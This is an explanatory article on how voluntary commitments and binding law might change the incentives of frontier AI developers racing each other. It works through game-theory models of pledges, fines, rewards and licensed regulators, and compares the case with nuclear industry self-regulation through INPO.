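# Combining voluntary rules and binding law to change the incentives of AI developers in a race

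## Soft law, hard law and the incentive to race

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, staff and investment. This competition becomes a race when the reward for being first is large enough to tempt them to spend less time or money on safety. Companies spend both when they test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and let outsiders check it. The expense and delay make up the safety cost, which a rival may choose to avoid. Governments, researchers and the companies have tried both voluntary practices and binding laws to address this problem, and much of AI governance now concerns how to make voluntary practices binding.

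Soft law means rules that set real expectations but that no government can directly enforce. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) counts private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and certification programmes as soft law. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, ten commitments to "responsible development" whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

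Hard law means binding rules, such as statutes and regulations, that courts or agencies can enforce with penalties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest example so far. Hardening is the process by which a voluntary practice becomes binding or gains legal consequences. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. This shows only that the documents are similar, and legislators might have arrived at transparency rules without the guidelines.

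Soft law can be difficult to distinguish from hard law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts rules by their formal status, so a regulator's statement of what it expects usually counts as soft law. The survey leaves out voluntary codes that companies opt into, except those that create a presumption of conformity. A company that follows such a code is presumed to comply with a law already in force until someone shows otherwise, so the code has some legal force even though it is voluntary.

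### Why a careful developer may still cut corners

A lab whose leaders sincerely want safe systems may have to decide whether to spend three more months on testing. If its rivals also wait, they all lose three months but keep their relative positions. If its rivals don't wait, the lab may lose the lead while adding little safety, because the rivals will still release poorly tested systems. Each lab's decision therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this as a collective action problem.

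*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy the stakes of all. A lab that speeds up keeps the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds, so it is tempted to race. In Gan's calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research.

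Gan then removes the two forces in turn. If full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the prize first closes over nine tenths of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. At a 25 per cent chance, it closes 69 per cent. The order matters a good deal, and averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 and 44 per cent of the gap respectively. These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the model's labs would devote half their computing power to research. The qualitative result is more useful. When one lab holds back alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if the same rule bound everyone.

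Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers expected a higher maximum to make players more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

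The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had played Unsafe. Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk, but the evidence was weaker. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Both findings come from exploratory work done after the planned tests had failed. Unlike AI developers, the players also bore all the risk of their own recklessness.

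Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which firms build products on an AI provider's system. Failures cost these firms money, so they will pay more for access to a safer system, and competition among them generally raises investment in safety. But this incentive covers only harm that the firms themselves bear, not harm to people outside the contract.

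### The pacing problem

If the trouble is that rivals might not take care, a law that binds all of them looks like the obvious answer. The standard objection is that law arrives too late. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and others call this the pacing problem: technology changes faster than governments can write rules for it. (The name has nothing to do with proposals for "pacing" AI, which means slowing its development on purpose.)

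In an interview, Carnegie Council's *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez explained why law lags behind technology. Gutierrez said that developing a new technology takes money and ideas, while passing a statute requires legislators, an executive and the affected interests to agree. Marchant recalled a closed meeting about nanotechnology some 15 years earlier, where the American agencies all said that they needed definitions and measurement methods before they could regulate, and that this would take ten years. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he noted that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

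Marchant's case for soft law rests on more than speed. AI cuts across industries and agencies, some of its risks fall outside every agency's remit, and governments hesitate to burden their own industry when other countries are competing with it. This hesitation reflects a race between states, like the one between developers. Soft law avoids some of these obstacles because anyone can adopt it quickly, revise it, try several versions at once and apply it across borders. Marchant still calls it a second-best solution. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* goes further, arguing that soft law is better than precautionary rules that delay or block useful technology.

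In 2019 Marchant thought it safe to say that no comprehensive AI regulation would come for some time unless a disaster provoked it. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but the EU passed one in 2024 without a disaster. How long comprehensive regulation takes therefore depends a good deal on the legislature.

Marchant himself raises a harder problem for soft law in a race. Guidelines work best when every company has its own reason to follow them, such as making its products compatible with those of other companies. It is much harder to get companies to follow guidelines that reduce their profits, as safety guidelines do in a race.

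### What 634 programmes had in common

Marchant and Gutierrez's centre at Arizona State University compiled the largest collection of AI soft law of its time. According to *Soft law 2.0*, the team found 634 programmes that met the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance of AI methods or applications, and had appeared by the end of 2019. The earliest dated from 2001. The team coded the programmes with 14 variables and 93 themes and sub-themes. It searched mainly in English and used Google Translate for some other languages, so it will have missed programmes elsewhere.

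More than half of the collection, 344 programmes, consisted of recommendations or strategies, and another 158 were statements of principle. Only 16 were certification or voluntary programmes. Governments alone created 36 per cent, so soft law includes much more than companies regulating themselves. The US government has continued to use it. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked labs to submit unreleased frontier models for federal review and forbade mandatory licensing. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) calls this a textbook example of soft law.

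Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* found that about 30 per cent of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The count is generous because it includes staff training, budgets and internal committees as well as checks by third parties, but it may miss mechanisms that programmes never publicised. The data end before the labs began publishing safety frameworks, which set out their policies on testing for dangerous capabilities.

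Gutierrez drew on earlier case studies to identify three reasons why organisations comply with soft law. They expect hard law to follow if they don't, they hope to avert hard law (as video-game publishers did with their ratings board), or they gain something directly, such as reputation or protection from lawsuits. Most of these incentives depend on a legislature or court that could act, so without the prospect of hard law, the main remaining incentive is reputation.

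### From race avoidance to a proposed regulator

Attempts to design rules that address the race itself go back at least to 2017. On 29 May of that year, GoodAI, an AI research company in Prague, hosted a workshop with the AI Roadmap Institute, which it had founded. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) worried that the first general AI system might give its owner a decisive lead, and that developers would stop prioritizing slow safety work. They wanted an incentive robust enough to influence even unknown developers.

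At a second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October, participants discussed trust, regulation and self-regulation. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership reported a suggestion that, because competition is also a stimulus, it might be better to guide the race than to avoid it. The workshops produced more questions than mechanisms. GoodAI then launched a public competition for solutions, which Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues list in *Artificial General Intelligence* among the field's new projects of the time.

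*Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (Worley, October 2018) proposed a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry sets up and funds to write rules for its members and check that they comply. The argument starts with two companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as a human at every task. Each must spend $1 trillion to reach a market worth $4 trillion. If they tie, each nets $1 trillion, but if one wins outright, it nets $3 trillion and the other loses $1 trillion.

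Each company earns $1 trillion if both cooperate, and the same if both race. If only one races, it earns $3 trillion and the other loses $1 trillion. Racing is worth $2 trillion more whatever the rival does, so Worley concludes that only penalties above $2 trillion would make cooperation more profitable. To reach that level, the organisation would have to combine contractual fines, public disapproval and, at the extreme, the forced shutdown of any AGI built in defiance. It would also need inspections to show each company that the other was keeping its word.

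That sum assumes that inspectors catch every cheat. If they catch half, the penalty has to exceed $4 trillion, the size of the entire market. No private body could collect it, and Worley accepts that some measures may need the power of states. Voluntary membership is another weakness, because if nine labs out of ten join, the tenth is free to race against nine slower competitors. Worley also lists the danger that the organisation would make it seem that more safety work was being done than really was.

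Worley's companies care only about money. Suppose instead that each also values a safe outcome at $3 trillion, and that the outcome is safe only if both hold back. If its rival holds back, holding back is now worth $4 trillion to a company, and racing is worth $3 trillion. If its rival races, a company still loses $1 trillion by holding back and gains $1 trillion by racing. With these values, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two thirds.

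### What a rule can change

Cutting corners pays when the money and time saved, plus the better chance at the prize, outweigh the expected penalty plus the developer's own share of the expected harm. In symbols:

C + w × P > q × F + s × H

Here C is the safety cost saved, w the gain in the chance of winning, P the prize, q the chance of being caught, F the penalty, H the expected harm added and s the share of it that the developer bears. Beliefs about rivals enter through w and H, since both depend on what the others do. A rule can therefore act on six incentives:

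- The safety cost. Subsidies lower it, and in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* they raise both safety investment and profits, at public expense.
- The penalty for cutting corners. In the same model fines raise safety investment without public money, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI.
- The chance of being caught. For a company that weighs only averages, a fine of $10 million with a one-in-ten chance of detection deters no more than a certain fine of $1 million.
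- The prize for being first. In Gan's model it disappears if every lab publishes its findings at once, though real releases come late and incomplete.
- Who pays for harm. Liability moves the cost of an accident from strangers back to the developer.
- What each developer believes about its rivals. Credible inspection can change this even if nobody ever pays a fine.

However many companies sign a rule, it won't change the race unless it changes at least one of the six factors. Even then, the change may be too small, as Worley's figures in the trillions suggest.

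### How soft law hardens

Voluntary practices acquire legal consequences by several routes:

- A statute can require companies to publish their safety policies and follow them.
- A safe harbour can protect a company from liability, or give it a defence, if it followed a recognised standard.
- A regulator can recognise a code, so that following it counts towards compliance with the law.
- The law on deceptive claims lets the US Federal Trade Commission pursue a company that publicly adopts a code and then breaks it.
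- Courts can treat a private standard as a measure of reasonable care, so that ignoring it becomes evidence of negligence.
- Insurers and buyers can make a standard a condition of cover or of a contract.

These routes apply to different companies. Deceptive-claims law applies only to companies that have made promises, and it is easier to use against a precise promise than a vague one. This gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less. An insurer's terms matter only to companies that want the insurance.

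Liu compares two American cases from outside AI. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, issued a voluntary framework for cybersecurity. Two years later officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around it, without any new law. In 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo gave the agencies 90 days to report on how they were applying the framework, with their technology budgets at stake. Contractors began applying it too, and states including Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah gave companies that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The framework is generally still voluntary for private infrastructure companies.

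The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, by contrast, never became binding law. The Obama administration published it in 2012 as a voluntary code and said it would work with Congress to make it law. A draft bill followed in 2015. Industry said it would block innovation, advocacy groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws, and no one in Congress sponsored it.

Liu's explanation is that the government controlled the budgets and contracts of those it wanted to bind in the first case, but did not have that control over Facebook or Google in the second. Two cases are too few to confirm this, and Liu acknowledges that privacy was also the more divisive subject. Liu expects government purchasing to work for AI because the labs want federal contracts. How well it works will depend on how much those contracts are worth compared with the reward for being first.

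## A game-theory model of pledges, sanctions and racing

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira et al., 2019) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race to find out when regulation would help. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts et al., 2021) uses the model to test a combination of voluntary rules and binding law. In this version, companies can choose whether to pledge to act safely, but those that break their pledge face a sanction.

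### How the race works

Two companies compete to reach a goal, such as dominance in some field of AI. In each round, a company plays either SAFE, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. (Here s is a speed, not the share of harm that a developer bears.) A company that always plays SAFE reaches the goal in W rounds, and one that always plays UNSAFE reaches it in W/s rounds.

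The companies also sell products during the race, dividing a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a prize, B, and companies that tie split it. A company that wins or ties after playing UNSAFE throughout has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster that wipes out all its gains. If it played UNSAFE only half the time, the probability is half as large.

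In the main example, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. Leaving aside the prize and the disaster, a company earns the following in each round:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays SAFE | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Company plays UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

Fernández Domingos and Han used the same four numbers in their experiment with human players, but the prize was only 100 and races lasted nine rounds on average.

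UNSAFE pays more whatever the rival does, but these sums are tiny next to the prize. The second table adds the prize and the risk of disaster. It gives a company's average earnings per round when each side sticks to one strategy for the whole race:

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Company always SAFE | B/2W + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| Company always UNSAFE | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + 2.4) = (1 − p_r) × 152.4 | (1 − p_r) × (sB/2W + 2) = (1 − p_r) × 77 |

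A safe company with an unsafe rival earns only 0.6 because it never wins the prize. The unsafe company wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time a safe company would need, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it instead of 100.

When the chance of disaster is 0.5, two safe companies earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn 38.5 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 76.2 and its rival earns 0.6. Each company therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

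When the risk of disaster is 0.2, however, two unsafe companies earn 61.6 each, more than the 51 they would earn by being safe, because disaster is unlikely enough for the extra speed to outweigh the danger. A blanket penalty harsh enough to make both safe would reduce each company's earnings by 10.6 per round. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

### Three zones

When the prize is large compared with the income along the way, two thresholds describe the race. The first is the value of p_r above which two safe companies do better collectively than two unsafe ones. This requires B/2W > (1 − p_r) × sB/2W, which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33.

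The other threshold determines which behaviour is more likely to spread. The model has a population of 100 companies that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. SAFE is more likely to displace UNSAFE than the reverse if it earns more than UNSAFE in total against one safe rival and one unsafe rival. Without the small terms, B/2W must exceed (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W, which gives p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.78.

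The two thresholds divide races into three zones:

- In the innovation zone, where p_r is below 0.33, companies play UNSAFE and are better off for it.
- In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, they would be better off if all played SAFE, but UNSAFE spreads.
- In the compliance zone, above 0.78, the danger is great enough that SAFE spreads without any regulation.

Han and colleagues concluded that rules that change behaviour are needed only in the dilemma zone. Within that zone, the incentives depend on the level of risk. At a risk of 0.7, a company with a safe rival earns 51 by staying safe and 45.7 by cheating, so it has no reason to cheat if it trusts the rival. If the rival is unsafe, the company earns 0.6 by staying safe and 23.1 by cheating. Credible inspection might be enough to keep both companies safe at this level of risk. Below a risk of about two thirds, trust is not enough,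 because cheating earns more even against a rival that is certain to be safe.

In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a company starts with SAFE and then copies its rival's previous move. This doesn't help in a short race, because an unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round and the copying company never catches up.

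In the model, unsafe companies also have some chance of being found out and losing that round's income. This risk makes almost no difference in a short race, because the income is a few units and the prize is worth 150 per round. A penalty that reduces only a lab's current revenue may be similarly weak if the lab believes it is close to something much more valuable. In a race of a million rounds, the prize matters little, and both copying and monitoring have much more effect.

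### How large a fine would have to be

In Han and colleagues' model, punishment slows a company down, whereas California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act rely on fines. The papers do not calculate a fine, but their payoffs imply its minimum size. At a risk of 0.5, a company with a safe rival gains 76.2 − 51 = 25.2 per round by cheating, so a fine it is certain to pay must exceed 25.2 to deter it. To make safe development the better choice whatever the rival does, the fine must exceed 38.5 − 0.6 = 37.9.

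If enforcement is uncertain, these figures have to be divided by the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Minimum fine per round if the rival is safe | Minimum fine per round whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 25.2 | 37.9 |
| One in two | 50.4 | 75.8 |
| One in ten | 252 | 379 |

An unsafe company finishes in about 67 rounds, so a guaranteed fine of 25.2 per round totals about 1,680, or a sixth of the prize. If an inspector examines each race once and catches one offender in ten, the fine has to reach 16,800 to keep the same expected value, which is more than the prize. A company may not have that much, especially after a disaster has wiped out its gains.

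Halving the prize leaves the zones almost unchanged, because both thresholds depend only on speed and risk. But it cuts the fine needed when the rival is safe from 25.2 to 12.7, assuming the fine is certain to be imposed. An agreement to share the winnings could therefore make a modest fine effective, even if the agreement did not end the race by itself.

The same arithmetic weakens the case against blanket penalties. Cheating is more tempting when the risk is lower, so deterring it takes a larger fine. At a risk of 0.2, the fine would have to exceed 70.9 to deter a company from playing unsafe against a safe rival. A fine of just over 50 per round, imposed with certainty, would deter unsafe play throughout the dilemma zone but leave it profitable in nearly all of the innovation zone. That fine is about half the prize divided by the number of rounds, so the regulator would need to know the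 value of the prize but not the risk. Companies in the innovation zone would lose most of their earnings to fines and would no doubt object, but the money would go to public funds and development would continue at full speed. Over-regulation in the model comes mainly from penalties that slow or stop companies.

### Punishing only broken pledges

A regulator that punishes companies by slowing them down needs to know which zone a race is in, and early in a technology's development it probably won't. Han and colleagues looked for a rule that works without this knowledge. Before each race, the two companies can agree to play SAFE in every round. The agreement stands only if both accept. A company that refuses can play UNSAFE without punishment, but one that accepts and then plays UNSAFE is slowed down, either by its rival, which also loses some speed, or by an outside institution.

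The simulation includes five strategies:

- Pledge and punish: the company plays SAFE if its rival also pledges and UNSAFE if it doesn't, and it punishes a rival that cheats.
- Pledge without punishing: the company behaves in the same way but leaves the cost of punishment to others.
- Safe without a pledge: the company refuses to pledge but plays SAFE anyway.
- False pledge: the company promises to be safe and then plays UNSAFE.
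- Open refusal: the company makes no promise and plays UNSAFE.

This can work because a company that openly refuses to pledge cannot take advantage of a careful pledger, which also plays UNSAFE when its offer fails. At a risk of 0.5, a company earns 38.5 by refusing and 51 under an agreement, less any small cost of making one, so it does better to pledge. At a risk of 0.2, it earns 61.6 by refusing and 51 by pledging, so it refuses, and so does its rival. In each case, the companies reach the outcome that is better for both, and no regulator has to estimate the risk.

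A company could still gain by making a false pledge, which would earn it 76.2 at a risk of 0.5 if nobody punished it. In one set of simulations, punishment slows the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the honest punisher wins. In another set, each loses 1 unit of speed. The punisher then stops while the cheat continues at 0.5 and wins, and some cheats survive in the population.

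Han and colleagues compared pledges with a system that punishes all unsafe play:

| Zone | Punishment for all unsafe play | Punishment only for broken pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Cheap, effective punishment makes companies safe in much of the zone, at a loss to them | Open refusal dominates |
| Dilemma | Costly punishment leaves much of the zone unsafe | Pledge and punish dominates at lower risks, safe without a pledge at higher ones |
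| Compliance | Safe play dominates | Safe without a pledge dominates |

The results were similar when an institution imposed the punishment. A lighter penalty caused less over-regulation in the system without pledges, but in both systems it also reduced unsafe play less in the dilemma zone.

As the paper points out, this goes beyond soft law in the usual sense. The company is free not to sign, but once it signs, it faces something close to hard law. American law on deceptive claims also binds only companies that have made promises, but it gives them less reason to make any. A company that promises nothing does not cause its rivals to drop their own precautions, so it loses little by staying silent.

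### Rewards for careful rivals

Companies could help careful rivals instead of punishing careless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in the same race. A company could give up some of its own speed either to slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or to help a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff.

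In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduced unsafe play more than rewards did. Strong enough punishment worked even when it slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Rewards did better only when they were large and sped up the recipient much more than they slowed the giver. In one such case, the giver lost 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gained 3. The paper's formula implies that companies that reward each other can then hold out against unsafe ones at any risk above 0.44, instead of 0.78.

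Companies that reward others with help remain rare, because a company that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that gives it. These rewarders mainly make it easier for other safe companies to spread. When the simulation included both punishers and rewarders, punishers tended to replace rewarders.

Rewards did no harm in the innovation zone, whereas effective punishment slowed companies there that, according to the model, should be left alone. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products. That advice depends on over-regulation being seriously harmful. If a mistake could do great harm to the public, uncertainty about the risk is also a reason for sanctions.

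### Paying regulators to be vigilant

Sanctions require someone to detect unsafe work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race to include a regulatory market, in which governments set safety targets and license private regulators, and every AI company must hire one. A regulator can pay for good evaluation tools, which catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time in the main example, or save the money and catch nobody. A regulator that invests in the tools loses 1 unit per company, while one that doesn't breaks even. The companies see whether the regulator has invested before they decide how to behave.

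The government might offer regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, but this fails in the model. If companies behave well whenever their regulator is good, a good regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to UNSAFE. With a bounty of 1.2, a good regulator could not cover its costs even if every company were unsafe, because it would collect only 0.72 on average. A bigger bounty could cover those costs while companies were unsafe, but it would still pay nothing once they behaved.

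Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays the regulator 1.2 for every company it oversees and takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct. A good regulator whose companies behave well now makes a profit of 0.2, while a careless one makes nothing because its companies misbehave and it loses the payment. Many regulators in the dilemma zone learned to invest under this scheme, whereas almost none did under bounties.

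A government inspector with the same 60 per cent detection rate deterred even more unsafe play in the dilemma zone. But it also kept punishing companies in the innovation zone, where private regulators mostly stopped investing because their efforts deterred nobody. Overall, the private market did better in the model, though this again depends on how much over-regulation matters.

The scheme would be difficult in practice because the government has to find out what the regulator missed before it can take its money back. If it could always do so in time, it would hardly need the regulator. More plausibly, it would learn of some failures later, from an accident or a leak, when a company might already have won the prize. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need strong monitoring of their own. They also discuss the danger that companies could win over their regulators with favours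 or future business, but the model leaves this out.

### More than two companies

The frontier has more than two labs, which makes the dilemma worse. In a race among N companies, Han and colleagues found that the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With s = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 for two companies to 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five. With more companies, it is more likely that at least one is unsafe and beats all the careful ones.

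The study of pledges covers only pairs and leaves larger groups to future work. Its agreement stands only if every party accepts, so in a direct extension to five labs, a single refusal would release the other four. An agreement binding only the labs that chose to join would avoid this, but outsiders could still race, as they could with Worley's voluntary organisation.

Newer models disagree about whether restraint can last without an enforcer. In Gan's model, labs would break a voluntary pledge to a common limit on the computing power they put into research, because each would gain by speeding up again. If the labs start level and one holds back slightly, its rivals' response depends on the number of labs and on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would lose in a catastrophe. With three labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times that loss. With four,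 it must be more than eight times. Below these thresholds, the rivals speed up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models two firms that advance AI while safety research improves at its own steady rate. In one scenario, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader gets some distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. This can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it. It is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster, when the danger is greater and when firms care more about the future. But racing can also be an equilibrium, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Which equilibrium the firms settle on may depend on what they expect of each other, and a public pledge could influence those expectations.

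Experiments so far provide little evidence about how the number of competitors affects the race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race in groups of up to five. The effect of adding players varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but failed to track the state of the game or miscalculated the expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

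### Risk, time and harm to others

Companies in the model learn by copying whoever has done well. This works if they run many races and disasters happen often enough to show up in the results, but it works badly for a rare catastrophe, because reckless companies look successful until it happens. Bova and colleagues also note that large AI companies may look further ahead and copy each other less than the model assumes.

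Human players did not follow the theory closely either. In Fernández Domingos and Han's version of the model, a different strategy dominates at each of the three risk levels if players reliably copy those who do better. The version that best fitted real players' behaviour had much weaker copying and more random experimentation, which made the differences between risk levels less clear. The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 are probably best used to predict the direction in which behaviour shifts as risk changes, since real companies are unlikely to change course at a precise level of risk.

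A less obvious assumption is that earnings should be compared per round, which gives a company that finishes sooner a higher score even if it wins the same prize. This makes sense if the company can go straight on to another race, but total earnings may be the better measure for a race that happens only once. On that measure, two unsafe companies earn 5,133 × (1 − p_r) each and two safe ones earn 5,100, so both companies are better off if both are safe whenever the risk is above 1 per cent. The innovation zone almost disappears, and the dilemma zone runs from a risk of nearly zero to about two thirds.

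The model's weighting of speed can produce odd results. In an illustration for large language models, Bova and colleagues use a disaster risk of about 50 per cent and make unsafe development four times as fast as safe development. The risk is then below the lower threshold of 0.75, so in the model this is a race in which regulation would mostly do harm. Few governments would accept an even chance of disaster in return for faster development.

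The model also omits harm to people outside the race. Han and colleagues tested a version in which an unsafe company's disaster also destroys some or all of its rival's earnings, but the thresholds for a short race did not change, because a safe company with an unsafe rival has almost nothing to lose. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe companies together earn 21.2 more per round than two safe ones. If they do more than that much harm to the public per round on average, society would be better off with both of them safe. Under the pledge system, however, both would refuse to sign and nobody would punish them.

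Bova and colleagues found that over-regulation largely stops being a concern once the harm to outsiders reaches about a fifth of the benefit of having AI sooner. They see voluntary agreements as a useful addition to government targets but not a replacement, because companies have no reason to consider harm to others when they decide whether to pledge.

A rule's effect also depends on which companies it covers and how strict it is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist, each subject to its own minimum level of investment in safety. In this model, setting a minimum too low can do more harm than good.

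*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly that most models of this kind assume the winner takes everything. Labs also share safety benchmarks and test each other's systems, and several of them may be able to prosper at once. The dilemma would then be milder than the example with a prize of 10,000 suggests.

### Seeing breaches and refusing to pledge

In the pledge model, a company always learns whether its rival played SAFE in the last round, but a real lab that skips a safety test is harder to catch. If a cheat who is caught loses the race and earns almost nothing, inspectors at a risk of 0.5 would have to catch about one cheat in three to make cheating unprofitable against an honest rival, since two thirds of 76.2 is roughly 51. Near the bottom of the dilemma zone, they would have to catch about half. These rates are not impossibly high, but they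 assume that inspectors act before the cheat has won.

Leaving companies free not to pledge works only if refusing is unattractive, and in the model that depends on the threat that companies willing to pledge will become reckless too if others refuse. A lab with sincere concerns about safety might not carry out that threat, and the public would not want it to. If the lab stays careful, a rival that refuses to pledge earns 76.2 instead of 38.5 at a risk of 0.5, and the incentive to sign disappears. A government could replace the threat with another penalty for refusing, such as the loss of public contracts, but at that level of risk the penalty would have to reduce the company's payoff by more than 25.2 per round.

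## Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

Decades before AI developers tried to regulate themselves, the American nuclear power and chemical industries each wrote their own safety rules after a disaster. Nuclear utilities set up an inspectorate after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and an insurer and a federal regulator gave its judgements force. Chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct after the Bhopal leak of 1984, but for more than ten years they graded themselves and in practice faced no penalty for violating it. The two cases show how companies behave with and without penalties for breaking safety commitments.

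### Why nuclear utilities began inspecting each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

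In the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees considers INPO a surprising success. Officials said that before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Walter McCarthy, chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his counterparts at other utilities that this had to end: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain why nuclear utilities had a stronger reason than banks to restrain each other. Electricity can come from other sources, so a single accident could lead a country to close all its reactors. The public regards finance as essential, which protects the other banks when one is reckless. Utilities also had less to gain from taking risks, because government agencies regulated their revenues.

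### Inspections, grades and consequences

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the process in 2010. A team of about 20 spent two weeks studying a plant's data and two weeks on site. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and training. INPO discouraged box-ticking and judged plants against standards that often went beyond the law.

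INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and keeps the grades from the public. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. In 2010 about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO then congratulated the plants with a 1 at a larger dinner.

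Low grades also cost utilities money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer they own, charges lower premiums to sites with better grades. The insurer expects its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and by 2010 no utility had tried to leave INPO. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, adds that the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on accident liability, made the plants "the effective insurers of each other".

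The *United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published with a chapter by INPO, describes INPO's formal powers. If a utility doesn't respond to criticism, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules, it first tells the utility to report itself. If the utility doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

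The best-known test of these powers was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. Despite further inspections, meetings and letters, the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy the inspectors. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to restart the plant, and several top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

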